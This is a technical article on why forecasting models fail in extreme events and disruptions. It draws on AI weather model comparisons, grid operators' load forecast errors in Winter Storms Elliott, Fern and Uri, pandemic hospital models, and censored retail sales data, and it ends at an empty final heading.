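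Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models did better on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was better at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in short-range forecasts. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. The researchers concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

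The study first appeared in 2025 as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Several replies in 2026 raise serious doubts about the cap.

The main problem is selecting cases by their outcome. Suppose that on a given day temperatures of 38, 40, 42 and 44 °C are equally likely, and the local record is 41 °C. A model trained on squared error should forecast the average, which is 41 °C. On days that break the record, the average outcome is 43 °C, so this ideal forecast is on average 2 degrees too low. On days that break it by more than 2 degrees, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. The errors grow with the margin even though nothing caps the model's forecasts. A model that always forecast 44 °C would look much better on record-breaking days, because the test leaves out its false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. HRES is less affected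 because it simulates one possible course of the weather and does not average over many.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran further tests, including one on cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record. HRES still did better. But they generally compared AI forecasts with ERA5 and HRES forecasts with ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that changing only the reference used to measure errors can reverse the temperature ranking. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reference they used.

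Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both kinds of mistake in forecasts for 2022. Zhongwei Zhang also led the original study. The table gives the share of actual records each model missed and the share of its record forecasts that were false alarms, at lead times of one to ten days. Aurora is another AI model.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
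|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

Which model is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES missed 47 and raised 99 false alarms, while Aurora missed 73 and raised 11. HRES is the better choice if a missed record does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. Biegert and colleagues found that rankings on standard scores also depend on how the score treats false alarms. HRES did best on a score that ignores them, but at longer lead times it did worse than all the AI models on one that penalizes false alarms heavily.

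They also found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration, such as how often they forecast a record. In principle, a statistical correction can remove that difference. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied one and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the correction used the same data as the test, so an operator could not count on the full improvement in advance.

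### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid part of the problem by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, instead of a single average. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared how two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast heat in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble lowered its figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still gave more accurate probabilities for records.

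Which cases count as records depends on the data source. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record cases in ECMWF's analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, with only 317,268 in common. The AI models lost most of their clear advantage when judged against ERA5 and regained it when judged against weather stations, although about half of the station records still exceeded every member of the models' ensembles.

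Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on thresholds up to two standard deviations beyond the record, where the standard deviation measures how much the monthly extreme varies from year to year. For heat two days ahead, the AI models' advantage over the physics-based ensemble on a score for record temperatures grew from 18–34% at the record to 55–62% at the furthest threshold. Only 28 cases, some perhaps from the same heatwave, reached that threshold. The physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Part of the gain may also reflect a mismatch between that ensemble's climate and ERA5, which defined the records. For cold, with 203 cases, all four AI models also did better on the extremes that occurred. For wind, only one kept its advantage at every threshold and lead time.

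Results for cyclones are also better than early results suggested. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covered 178 tropical cyclones and found that the operational AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe.

These findings don't contradict the cyclone-removal experiment, because a local record may not be new to a model trained on data from the whole world. A July temperature never seen in London may be common in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A demand model for one country is more like the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms from any region, because the demand model has no data from other places to learn from.

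### Forecasting spikes in service outages

Some disruptions first appear as a spike in the series the model forecasts. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (Yim, 2025) used seven years of monthly outage counts for large machine-learning services to compare TimesFM, a time-series foundation model, with three simpler methods. One repeated the previous month's count, another averaged the last several months, and the third, an autoregressive model, used a weighted sum of recent counts. All four forecast one month ahead.

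Over the last six years, TimesFM's mean absolute error was 1.3% lower than the best moving average's, and its mean squared error was 12.4% lower. Squared error gives large misses more weight, so the larger reduction there suggests that most of the gain came in volatile months. In the last two years, when counts varied less, TimesFM's error was about 15% higher than the best moving average's.

The simpler methods failed in different ways. Suppose there are 10 outages in every month except one, which has 40. Repeating the previous month's count gives an error of 30 in the month of the spike and another 30 in the month after it. A six-month average also misses the spike by 30, and is then 5 too high for six months. The autoregressive model in Yim's study picked up spikes quickly but usually forecast further growth just as they ended. TimesFM adapted faster to both rises and falls. But a model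 can adapt only after the count has changed, and past counts may contain no sign of when a spike will begin.

Yim also split the outages by cause, which produced series that were usually zero. TimesFM had the lowest average error on these too, but a low average error can be misleading here. If more than half the months have no outages, always forecasting zero gives the lowest mean absolute error of any constant forecast, even though it never predicts an outage.

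### Extreme value theory

A planner who cannot predict when an extreme will come may still want to know how likely it is. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates the probability of values beyond those observed. One of its main results says that, for a broad range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is larger than y is

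P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where the scale σ sets the typical size of an excess and the shape ξ determines how quickly large ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, there is an upper limit, at σ/|ξ| above the threshold. When it is positive, there is no limit and very large values are more likely.

In the cold-weather example, suppose that daily peak demand exceeded 50 GW on ten days a year for ten years, and that σ is 1 GW. The planner wants to know how often it will exceed 60 GW, although the highest value on record is 55 GW. The answer depends mostly on ξ:

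| Shape ξ | Average time between days above 60 GW |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | never (the limit is 55 GW) |
| 0 | about 2,200 years |
| 0.2 | about 24 years |

With 100 independent excesses, the usual 95% margin of error for ξ is about ±0.2, so it would be hard to tell these cases apart from the data. The true margin is wider because days above 50 GW cluster in cold spells and are not independent. The calculation at least shows the uncertainty, whereas the tree and the network each return one number.

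The method also assumes that the distribution stays the same over time and that its tail can be inferred from the values already observed. A warming climate or a growing number of heat pumps violates the first assumption. The switch to less efficient heating below −5 °C violates the second, because no recorded day was cold enough for it to happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues argue more generally that skilful extrapolation requires explicit assumptions about how relationships continue beyond the data.

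Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting ideas from extreme value theory to the training of AI weather models, adding simulated extremes to the training data, and combining AI with physical equations. For electricity demand, a model of buildings and heaters would take the place of the physical equations. Such a model could represent the switch in heating before anyone had observed it in a cold spell, but only if the engineer knew to include it.

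## When the same inputs lead to different outcomes

A forecast can also fail when every input is familiar, as when an ice storm shuts schools and offices on an otherwise ordinary cold morning. This kind of change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, is called concept drift, and it can happen overnight during a disruption.

Much of the evidence comes from two American winter storms. Winter Storm Elliott covered most of the eastern United States in December 2022. *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), a joint report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets reliability standards for the grid (NERC), found that most grid operators at the centre of the storm significantly underestimated peak demand. When Winter Storm Fern arrived in January 2026, two of the largest operators overestimated demand.

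### How a disruption changes the relation

People and firms respond to a disruption. Commuters stay at home, shops close early, and a cryptocurrency mine may shut down when electricity costs more than the coins it would produce. Some also respond to the forecast. If an operator warns of record demand, large customers may cut their use enough to prevent it. A model trained on days without warnings has no examples of this response.

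Even responses that an operator has arranged in advance are hard to predict. During Winter Storm Elliott, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states, called on customers who had agreed to cut their electricity use in an emergency. The companies that manage these customers estimated a cut of 4,336 MW on the evening of 23 December but delivered about 1,100 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The next morning they estimated about 7,400 MW and delivered about 2,400 MW. Some customers may already have shut down for the holiday, leaving little to cut.

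The relation can also change because the engineer left out a variable that hardly ever varied. Let C be 1 on days when the weather closes schools and offices, and 0 on all other days. Then

P(Y|X) = P(Y|X, C=0) · P(C=0|X) + P(Y|X, C=1) · P(C=1|X)

A model without closures among its inputs estimates only P(Y|X), which can change in two ways. Closures may become more or less common at a given temperature, which changes the weights P(C|X). The effect of a closure on demand, P(Y|X, C=1), may also change, for example because more people work from home and heat their houses during the day. Adding closures to the inputs would account for the change in frequency but not the change in effect.

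Finally, disruptions break links between series that normally move together. Gas is usually cheaper than oil in PJM's region, so oil-fired plants mostly stand idle, but gas cost more than oil for most of Fern. Oil-fired plants produced an average of 3,516 MW over ten days, nearly six times their 2025 average of 604 MW, according to *Winter Storm Fern*, a presentation by PJM's independent market monitor (Romero Luna, 2026). Higher demand explains part of the increase, but a model trained on ordinary days to predict which plants run, without fuel prices among its inputs, would still have been badly wrong.

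Other links become stronger during a disruption, such as the link between one power operator's shortages and its neighbours'. An operator that runs short can normally buy power from its neighbours, because they are rarely short at the same time. FERC and NERC report that most operators in the path of Winter Storm Elliott had their highest demand and their worst plant failures within hours of one another, and most had no power to sell. Suppose each of three neighbours is short 5% of the time. If their shortages are independent, all three will be short together 0.0125% of the time, or one hour in 8,000, but if the same storms cause all the shortages, the figure is 5%, or one hour in 20.

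### Why more ordinary data does not help

In the running example, suppose that on cold working days the region draws 5,400 + 40D megawatts when schools and offices are open, where D is the number of degrees below 0 °C. A closure lowers demand by 600 MW. The chance of a closure rises by one percentage point per degree, so it is 5% at −5 °C and 10% at −10 °C. (These numbers are invented.) With enough data, a flexible model trained on squared error, without closures among its inputs, will settle on the average demand at each temperature:

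5,400 + 40D − 600 · 0.01D = 5,400 + 34D

At −10 °C, the model forecasts 5,740 MW. Actual demand is 5,800 MW if offices are open and 5,200 MW if they are shut. The forecast is therefore 60 MW too low on the nine days in ten when offices are open and 540 MW too high on the tenth. These errors average zero, so temperature alone cannot improve the forecast further. More years of data from the same climate would only make the 5,740 MW estimate more precise.

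The missing variable also distorts the estimated effect of cold. With offices open, each degree adds 40 MW, but the model has learned 34, because closures tend to come with cold and the model attributes part of their effect to the temperature. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. It does little harm as long as closures and cold coincide as they did in the training data. But the forecast will be 120 MW too low in a dry cold spell at −20 °C that closes nothing, and 588 MW too high in a snowstorm at −2 °C that closes everything.

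Adding closures to the inputs helps only if the records contain some. If C is 0 on every training day, its coefficient always multiplies zero, and every value of the coefficient fits the data equally well. This is an extreme case of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe. If a share s of n training days had closures, the standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

σ / √(n · s · (1 − s))

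where σ is the standard deviation of demand that the other inputs leave unexplained. With σ at 150 MW and ten closures in 1,000 winter days, the standard error is 47.7 MW. Another 1,000 days without a closure would lower it only to 47.6 MW, while ten more days with closures would lower it to about 34 MW. Even this is optimistic, because closures in the same storm are not independent and their effects differ.

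### Two storms with opposite errors

FERC and NERC report that many grid operators try to keep their forecast errors near or below 3%. PJM's error for the daily peak exceeded 3% on only one day between 1 and 23 December 2022. For 23 and 24 December, the average forecast error across all operators in the area FERC and NERC studied was just below 10%, according to *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas*, a summary by MRO, one of the regional bodies that took part in the study.

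The table compares forecast and actual peaks for PJM, MISO (which runs much of the grid in the Midwest), and ERCOT (which runs most of the grid in Texas). The Elliott figures come from PJM's report, the American Public Power Association's account of it, and S&P Global (2023). The Fern figures come from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026), ERCOT (2026), Romero Luna, and PA Environment Daily (2026), which relayed PJM's forecasts. Errors are shares of actual demand, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

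| Storm | Operator and day | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott | ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 | 73,658 | −8.0% |
| Elliott | MISO, 23 December | 100,033 | 105,916 | −5.6% |
| Elliott | PJM, 23 December | about 127,000 | about 136,000 | −6.6% |
| Elliott | PJM, 24 December | 121,723 | 131,113 | −7.2% |
| Fern | ERCOT, 26 January | about 84,500 | about 75,600 | +11.8% |
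| Fern | PJM, 27 January | 147,347 | under 140,000 | at least +5.2% |
| Fern | PJM, 29 January | 145,300 | 140,049 | +3.7% |
| Fern | PJM, 30 January | 148,000 | under 140,000 | at least +5.7% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. MISO and ERCOT made their Elliott forecasts one day ahead, while PJM made its Fern forecasts two to five days ahead, and longer lead times usually mean larger errors. PJM's Elliott forecasts were also worse at longer lead times. Its first forecast for 23 December was 14% too low, according to the FERC and NERC inquiry cited in E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’*.

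None of these errors is unique to machine learning. A grid operator's forecast combines a weather forecast, one or more statistical models and staff judgement. During Elliott, ERCOT's staff chose between in-house models and two vendors' models. Some operators also prefer to forecast too much demand rather than too little. An ERCOT spokesperson told S&P Global that its day-ahead forecast is usually above actual demand. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy explained that a high forecast puts more power plants on standby.

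The harm also differed. During Elliott, several operators in the Southeast cut more than 5,400 MW of customer demand in total to keep the grid stable. Low forecasts made it harder to prepare, but the larger problem was that 90,500 MW of generation failed at once. PJM and ERCOT got through Elliott without such cuts. During Fern, PJM had enough power but paid generators $805 million over ten days in uplift, which covers costs that market prices do not. Romero Luna does not say how much of this came from the high forecasts. PJM had also committed plants early because it was unsure of their gas supply and whether they would start in the cold.

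### Why forecasts for Elliott were too low

MRO attributes the low forecasts to inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in consumer behaviour, and a lack of past data on extreme cold during a holiday weekend. Only the change in behaviour is clearly concept drift. Extreme cold during a holiday weekend is an example of the new combinations discussed in the previous section.

PJM's report shows how the causes can overlap. PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which contained no cold as severe as Elliott's. Just before Christmas, the temperature also fell faster than it had in at least ten years. Holidays usually lower demand because workplaces close, and PJM's model accounted for that. But on 24 December 2022, the day's lowest demand was higher than the peak on the same date in any of the previous ten years. PJM concluded that extreme weather had coincided with a holiday,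 and that there was very little similar history to learn from. It did not estimate how much each cause contributed.

In Texas, the sources of error are easier to identify but no easier to measure. ERCOT (2023) reports that the weather forecast was wrong, with the cold front reaching the major cities several hours early and temperatures falling further than predicted. After a software update, ERCOT's in-house load models also mistakenly subtracted the usual holiday reduction twice. Its staff noticed that the forecasts for 23 and 24 December were obviously too low and switched to the vendors' models, whose forecasts were also too low, but by less. Itron, which supplied the software, told S&P Global that the software was not at fault and that ERCOT had not had a chance to test the changes thoroughly.

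ERCOT's demand forecasts for the morning of 25 December show why the two sources of error are hard to separate. ERCOT forecast 47,961 MW five days ahead and 58,262 MW one day ahead. Actual demand was 60,870 MW, so the first forecast was 21% too low and the second 4% too low. Between the two, the weather forecasts changed a great deal and ERCOT also changed models, so the improvement could have come from either change.

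The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, had a demand forecast error of about 9%. Its spokesperson told S&P Global that SPP had too little past data on extreme wind chill, and that its models might have lowered their forecasts to account for snow and ice that never came. If so, the error resembles the 120 MW shortfall in the example above. A model trained on data in which severe cold usually brought closures will forecast too little demand when severe cold comes without snow or ice.

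New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, forecast its peak on 24 December almost exactly. Its spokesperson could not give a specific reason, but noted that the region depends less on electricity for heating and that its temperatures may have been closer to normal. Both factors would have made the storm more like the days in the training data. ISO-NE had more trouble outside peak hours, when the cold air moved further east than expected.

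### Why forecasts for Fern were too high

Demand during Fern was high, but the forecasts were even higher. Romero Luna reports that PJM's average demand from 24 January to 2 February 2026 was 5.6% higher than in any earlier ten-day period.

An operator can separate weather error from model error by running the load model again with the weather that actually occurred:

total error = [f(forecast weather) − f(actual weather)] + [f(actual weather) − actual demand]

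The first bracket is the part of the error that came from the weather forecast. The second is the part that would have remained with a perfect weather forecast, including any effect of concept drift. In a curved model the two parts can partly cancel, so a small total error does not mean both are small.

PJM has not published such a rerun for Fern, but the figures in its presentation allow a rough estimate of how much of the forecast error came from the weather. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of about 147 GW for 27 January. It explained this figure as the January 2025 record of 144 GW, plus about 2 GW for growth in demand and about 2 GW because the forecast was 2 °F colder than the record day, which implies about 1 GW per degree. On 27 January the effective temperature, which accounts for wind, was 6 °F higher than forecast, enough to lower demand by about 6 GW. Actual demand was at least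 7.3 GW below the forecast, so the error in the weather forecast may explain most of the gap. But PJM rounded its figures. If the true value for the two degrees was between 1.5 and 2.5 GW, the weather's share was between 4.5 and 7.5 GW, a range too wide to show how much of the error closures caused.

PJM names closures as a cause and explains why they are hard to include. It must publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and demand peaks between 7 and 9 a.m. No single source collects the announcements, and they are hard to convert into megawatts. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common. So even a model that had learned the effect of closures perfectly would also need a forecast of which schools and offices will close.

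The forecast errors hardly affected PJM's monthly average. January included a major storm, and late in the month one of PJM's day-ahead forecasts was 7.65% too high. Yet Smith and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026) gives an average hourly error of 1.73% for January, slightly lower than the 1.78% in the previous month's *System Operations Report* (2026). Comparing the two averages would not have revealed the storm.

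ERCOT's error was larger, but its forecast of about 84,500 MW was conditional. It assumed that no customers would cut their use. ERCOT later estimated how much large customers had cut on the morning of Monday, 26 January:

| Customers | Estimated reduction (MW) |
|---|---|
| Oil and gas operations | about 4,200 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | about 4,100 |
| Steel manufacturing | 420 |
| Data centres | 170 |
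| Hydrogen and electrofuel plants | 75 |

Together these total 8,965 MW. Adding them to the actual peak of about 75,600 MW in the earlier table gave ERCOT an adjusted peak of 84,558 MW, within 0.1% of the forecast.

The close match could easily give too much confidence in the load model, but it may partly be luck, because it leaves out two known causes of the low demand. Two days after the storm, ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) listed both among the main reasons: clouds had kept parts of North Texas and the coast slightly warmer than expected, and schools and businesses had closed across the state. The list of reductions by large customers covers neither, and ERCOT had no figures for the closures. If clouds and closures together lowered the morning peak by 2,000 MW, for example, demand without them would have been about 86,600 MW, and the forecast would have been about 2,000 MW too low.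 The true amount may be smaller, because the closures mostly affected daytime hours.

Whether ERCOT's forecast was wrong also depends on its purpose. An operator deciding how many power plants to have ready may reasonably want to know how much power customers would use if none of them cut back. That figure will be a poor prediction of metered use if some do cut back. But a model retrained on the recorded 75,600 MW will forecast too little demand if the mines and oil fields stay open next time.

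In September 2026, FERC announced a joint report with NERC on the grid's performance during Fern and a second storm, Gianna. The report found no significant disruptions to the gas or electric system, but it listed better load forecasting among the remaining improvements, along with more gas infrastructure and closer coordination between the two industries.

### Hospital and bank models during the pandemic

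The COVID-19 pandemic changed the relation between inputs and outcomes for much longer than the few days a winter storm lasts. In hospitals, fever, rapid breathing and low oxygen had pointed to a familiar set of illnesses. From early 2020, a new disease produced the same readings with different risks. Many people with minor complaints also stayed away, which changed the mix of patients.

*Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift and detect emergent health risks for emergency department admissions during COVID-19* (Duckworth et al., 2021) tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The model, trained on visits from before the pandemic, was only slightly worse at ranking patients by risk during the pandemic than before it.

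A score that measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk can miss a serious failure. Suppose a model assigns risks of 10%, 20% and 40% to three groups of 100 patients each, predicting 70 admissions in total. If a pandemic doubles every risk, 140 patients will need a bed. The groups are still in the right order, so a doctor who uses the model to decide whom to see first loses little, but a manager who uses it to plan beds will have only half as many as the hospital needs.

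Hospitals also try to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from routine readings. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model and found that the number rose even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients. Readings from 100 of them trigger an alert, and 30 of those 100 have sepsis. The hospital then cancels routine operations, which removes 400 stable patients, and admits 100 people with COVID-19 whose readings also trigger alerts. It now has 700 patients and 200 alerts, twice as many for nurses to check. If 10 of the new patients have sepsis, the share of correct alerts falls from 30% to 20%. But severe COVID-19 can cause sepsis, and if 50 of the new patients have sepsis, the share rises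 to 40%. Staff can measure their extra work by counting alerts, but they cannot tell from the count whether the model became less accurate.

Banks' models were fitted to past recessions, when people who lost income often stopped repaying their loans. In 2020 the British government paid much of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and lenders let many borrowers postpone payments. A model that predicted defaults from the fall in economic activity could therefore forecast far too many. Once the support ended, it could also forecast too few.

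In a 2020 Bank of England survey, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, some banks reported that their machine-learning models had performed worse, but most did not. The survey relied on the banks' own judgement and came too early for them to know how well their models had predicted the pandemic's effect on repayment.

### Why a correction for one event can mislead in the next

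In most of these cases, the outcome depended on a factor that the model did not measure and that had rarely varied independently of its inputs. For the grid, these factors were closures, holidays in extreme cold and customers who switched off; for hospitals, a new disease; and for banks, government support. Models lost less performance where conditions stayed closer to the past, as may have happened in New England, or where the task needed only a ranking, as in the emergency department.

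An operator who corrects the model by the size of the error after such a failure can make a later forecast worse. PJM's actual peak on 24 December 2022 was 7.7% higher than the forecast. If PJM had raised its forecast for 27 January 2026 by the same percentage, it would have expected about 158,700 MW, more than 18,000 MW above actual demand. Correcting by the average of the two storms' errors would have made little difference in either storm, because the errors are similar in size and opposite in sign, so they nearly cancel.

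Temperature forecast errors can change direction even within one winter. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists temperatures lower than forecast among the challenges of mid-December 2025. Six weeks later, the forecasts for Fern were too cold. Lowering every forecast to correct for December's error would have made January's forecasts worse.

Retraining on the last storm has a similar weakness if the model still lacks the variable that made the outcomes differ. In Texas, Winter Storm Uri brought rain, snow or ice along with the cold in February 2021, Elliott brought hardly any, and Fern brought freezing precipitation again. A model trained on a storm with ice and closures will attribute some of the drop in demand to the cold, and will forecast too little demand in the next dry storm.

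A correction is more likely to carry over if it represents the cause. A load model with separate terms for cold, holidays, closures and large customers can combine them differently in each storm. The operator can then estimate what demand would be if schools closed but the mines kept running. Each term still needs data, and some of the effects will change. PJM would have to estimate the effect of a school closure from a handful of storms, while more and more parents work from home.

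## When the disruption damages the data itself

Retraining a model on records of a past storm helps only if those records are accurate. They may not be, because the event that changes the weather and people's behaviour can also freeze a sensor, empty a shelf or cut off a district's power.

### True and recorded values

Let Y\* be the true value of a quantity, such as the electricity that customers want to use, and Y the value in the database. The recording system turns one into the other:

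Y = g(Y\*, E)

where E stands for everything else that affects the record, such as whether the meters have a network connection. On ordinary days Y is so close to Y\* that engineers use it as if it were the true value. A disruption changes E, and the two values separate. The same can happen to an input, with a true value X\* and a recorded value X. A validation score cannot reveal the gap, because it compares the forecast with Y.

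Suppose customers in a region are using 5,000 MW, and an ice storm hits a district that accounts for a fifth of it. If falling branches cut the district's power lines, its customers use nothing, and the region's total falls to 4,000 MW. If the storm only disables the district's phone network, the customers keep using 1,000 MW but their meter readings don't arrive, so software that adds up the readings it receives also gives 4,000 MW. The recorded total is the same in both cases, but power plants have to supply 1,000 MW more in the second. A broken data join, in which records in two databases no longer match, can produce the same drop even when nothing has happened to the customers.

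### Sensors that fail in the storm they should measure

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Suppose a weather station ices up in severe cold. Over ten January nights, it records −4 °C on eight and fails on the other two, when the temperature is −16 °C. The recorded temperatures average −4 °C, while the true average is −6.4 °C.

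A live model needs a number for every input, so software usually fills the gap using a fixed rule. For example, a version of the demand model might update its forecast every hour using this station's readings. On cold working days with offices open, demand is again 5,400 MW plus 40 MW for each degree below 0 °C. The station reports −4 °C at midnight and then freezes. By 7:00 the temperature is −16 °C and demand is 6,040 MW.

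| Rule for filling the gap | Temperature the model receives | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | −4 °C | 5,560 | −7.9% |
| January average | −1 °C | 5,440 | −9.9% |
| Zero | 0 °C | 5,400 | −10.6% |

All three rules make the forecast too low, and all three produce temperatures that would pass a check against the past range. The effect of the zero rule depends on the unit. If the station reported in Fahrenheit, the rule would give the model 0 °F (about −18 °C), and the forecast would happen to be almost right.

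Repeating the last value works well to fill a ten-minute gap on a calm day, so it is a common choice and may look harmless in a backtest. It fails when the value is changing quickly, such as when a cold front arrives.

Gaps in recent demand, another of the model's inputs, can do similar damage. Suppose the model gives yesterday's demand a weight of one half. If yesterday's total is missing and the software enters zero, the forecast drops by about 2,500 MW, and the operator will notice. If only the one district's 1,000 MW is missing, the forecast drops by 500 MW, which the operator could mistake for the effect of a closure.

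An engineer can instead add an input that flags missing values. This works if gaps occur under the same conditions in training and in use. But if most past gaps came from maintenance that crews scheduled for mild weather, the model will have learned to predict mild-weather demand whenever a reading is missing. Readings from a neighbouring station are a better substitute, as long as the storm has not disabled that station too.

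A failed sensor may also keep reporting, which leaves no gap for a gap-filling rule to catch. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry into Winter Storm Uri, describes how this happens in power plants. Many plants measure water level, pressure and flow by comparing the pressure in two narrow, water-filled pipes called sensing lines. If the water in one line freezes, it no longer transmits the pressure and the reading is false. Plant operators often reported frozen transmitters, which convert the pressure difference into an electrical signal, but in almost all cases the sensing lines had frozen instead. These frozen lines forced many generating units to shut down. A model that predicts equipment failures from such readings would have received false inputs just as failures were multiplying.

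### Electricity demand during Winter Storm Uri

Labels can be wrong as well. When supply runs out, the records show only how much customers received:

Y = min(Y\*, c)

where c is the amount available. Statisticians call such a value censored. It gives a lower limit for demand, but a model trained on it in the usual way treats it as demand itself.

Uri censored electricity demand on a very large scale. Power plants and gas supplies failed in the cold, and grid operators cut off customers to prevent a complete collapse. Unlike the cryptocurrency mines that shut down during Fern, these customers had no choice. FERC and NERC put the cuts at 23,418 MW, the largest controlled cut in US history. That total is the sum of each operator's own peak cut: 20,000 MW in ERCOT, 2,718 MW in SPP and 700 MW in southern MISO.

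ERCOT's recorded load peaked at 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February, more than five hours before the first cuts. Adding 20,000 MW to that figure, for a total of almost 90,000 MW, would combine a peak from one evening with a cut from the next. ERCOT estimated that the peak without cuts would have been 76,800 MW, about 6,900 MW above the recorded peak (S&P Global, 2021).

That estimate dates from the week after the storm, when ERCOT's chief executive described the information in his *Review of February 2021 Extreme Cold Weather Event* as preliminary (Magness, 2021). The later inquiry supports the estimate, at least indirectly. FERC and NERC found that ERCOT's forecast of the winter peak was 33.1% too low once they counted the load that had been cut. Utility Dive (2021) gives that forecast as 57,699 MW, and raising it by 33.1% gives about 76,800 MW. The figures may match only because the inquiry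 used ERCOT's estimate. Nobody could measure what customers would have used, so any figure depends on assumptions about how they would have heated their homes.

The cuts reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m. on 15 February. If demand that evening was no higher than ERCOT's estimated peak, the recorded load was at most about 56,800 MW. Temperatures across the region were lowest on 15 and 16 February, so a model trained on these records would learn that demand falls sharply in extreme cold. The cuts in Texas lasted 70.5 hours, which is less than 1% of a year, but they covered many of the year's coldest hours, which the model needs in order to learn how people heat their homes in such weather.

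The terms in official statistics can add to the confusion. The federal Energy Information Administration's *Generators in Texas meet electric demand, avoid widespread outages* (2022) defines "actual demand" as the electricity that customers consume, and notes that it falls during outages even if they want more. It reports an hourly peak of 69,215 megawatt-hours for Uri and 68,862 for a cold snap in February 2022, a difference of about 0.5%. But by ERCOT's estimate of demand without cuts, the peak during Uri was roughly 8,000 MW higher than in the 2022 cold snap.

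### How a model learns from its own stock-outs

A grid operator at least knows when it has cut off customers, but a shop that sells out may record only its sales and may base its next order on them.

Suppose a shop sells bottled water. On days with a storm warning, demand is equally likely to be 200 or 400 bottles, so it averages 300. The shop stocks exactly what its model forecasts, and the first forecast is 300, the correct average. On half the days it sells 200 bottles, and on the other half it sells out at 300, so recorded sales average 250. The shop then retrains the model on those sales alone, and the new forecast is 250. (All these numbers are invented.)

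| Model | Forecast and stock | Average recorded sales | Average error against recorded sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 250 | 50 |
| After first retraining | 250 | 225 | 25 |
| After second retraining | 225 | 212.5 | 12.5 |
| After third retraining | 212.5 | 206.25 | 6.25 |

The forecast falls towards 200 bottles, a third below average demand. The model appears to improve because its error against recorded sales halves each time, but its average error against true demand stays at 100 bottles. Researchers call this a spiral-down effect, and *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) analyses it in a simulation of a retailer's stock decisions.

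Real sales data show the same bias. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains three months of hourly sales and stock records from 898 shops of a Chinese online grocer. The share of products out of stock was usually below 2% after the 6 a.m. delivery and reached 26% by 8 p.m. Rain made stock-outs more common, apparently because people who would have gone to outdoor markets ordered online instead. Forecasts from a neural network trained on the raw sales data were 7.4% too low overall and 11.5% too low for the best-selling products.

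The researchers tested these forecasts only on periods without stock-outs, because sales equalled demand only in those periods. Shops are more likely to sell out when demand is high, so the true shortfall may have been larger. The researchers also point out that several widely used retail forecasting datasets do not record stock-outs, so a zero may mean either that nobody wanted the product or that the shelf was empty.

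### Estimating demand that nobody recorded

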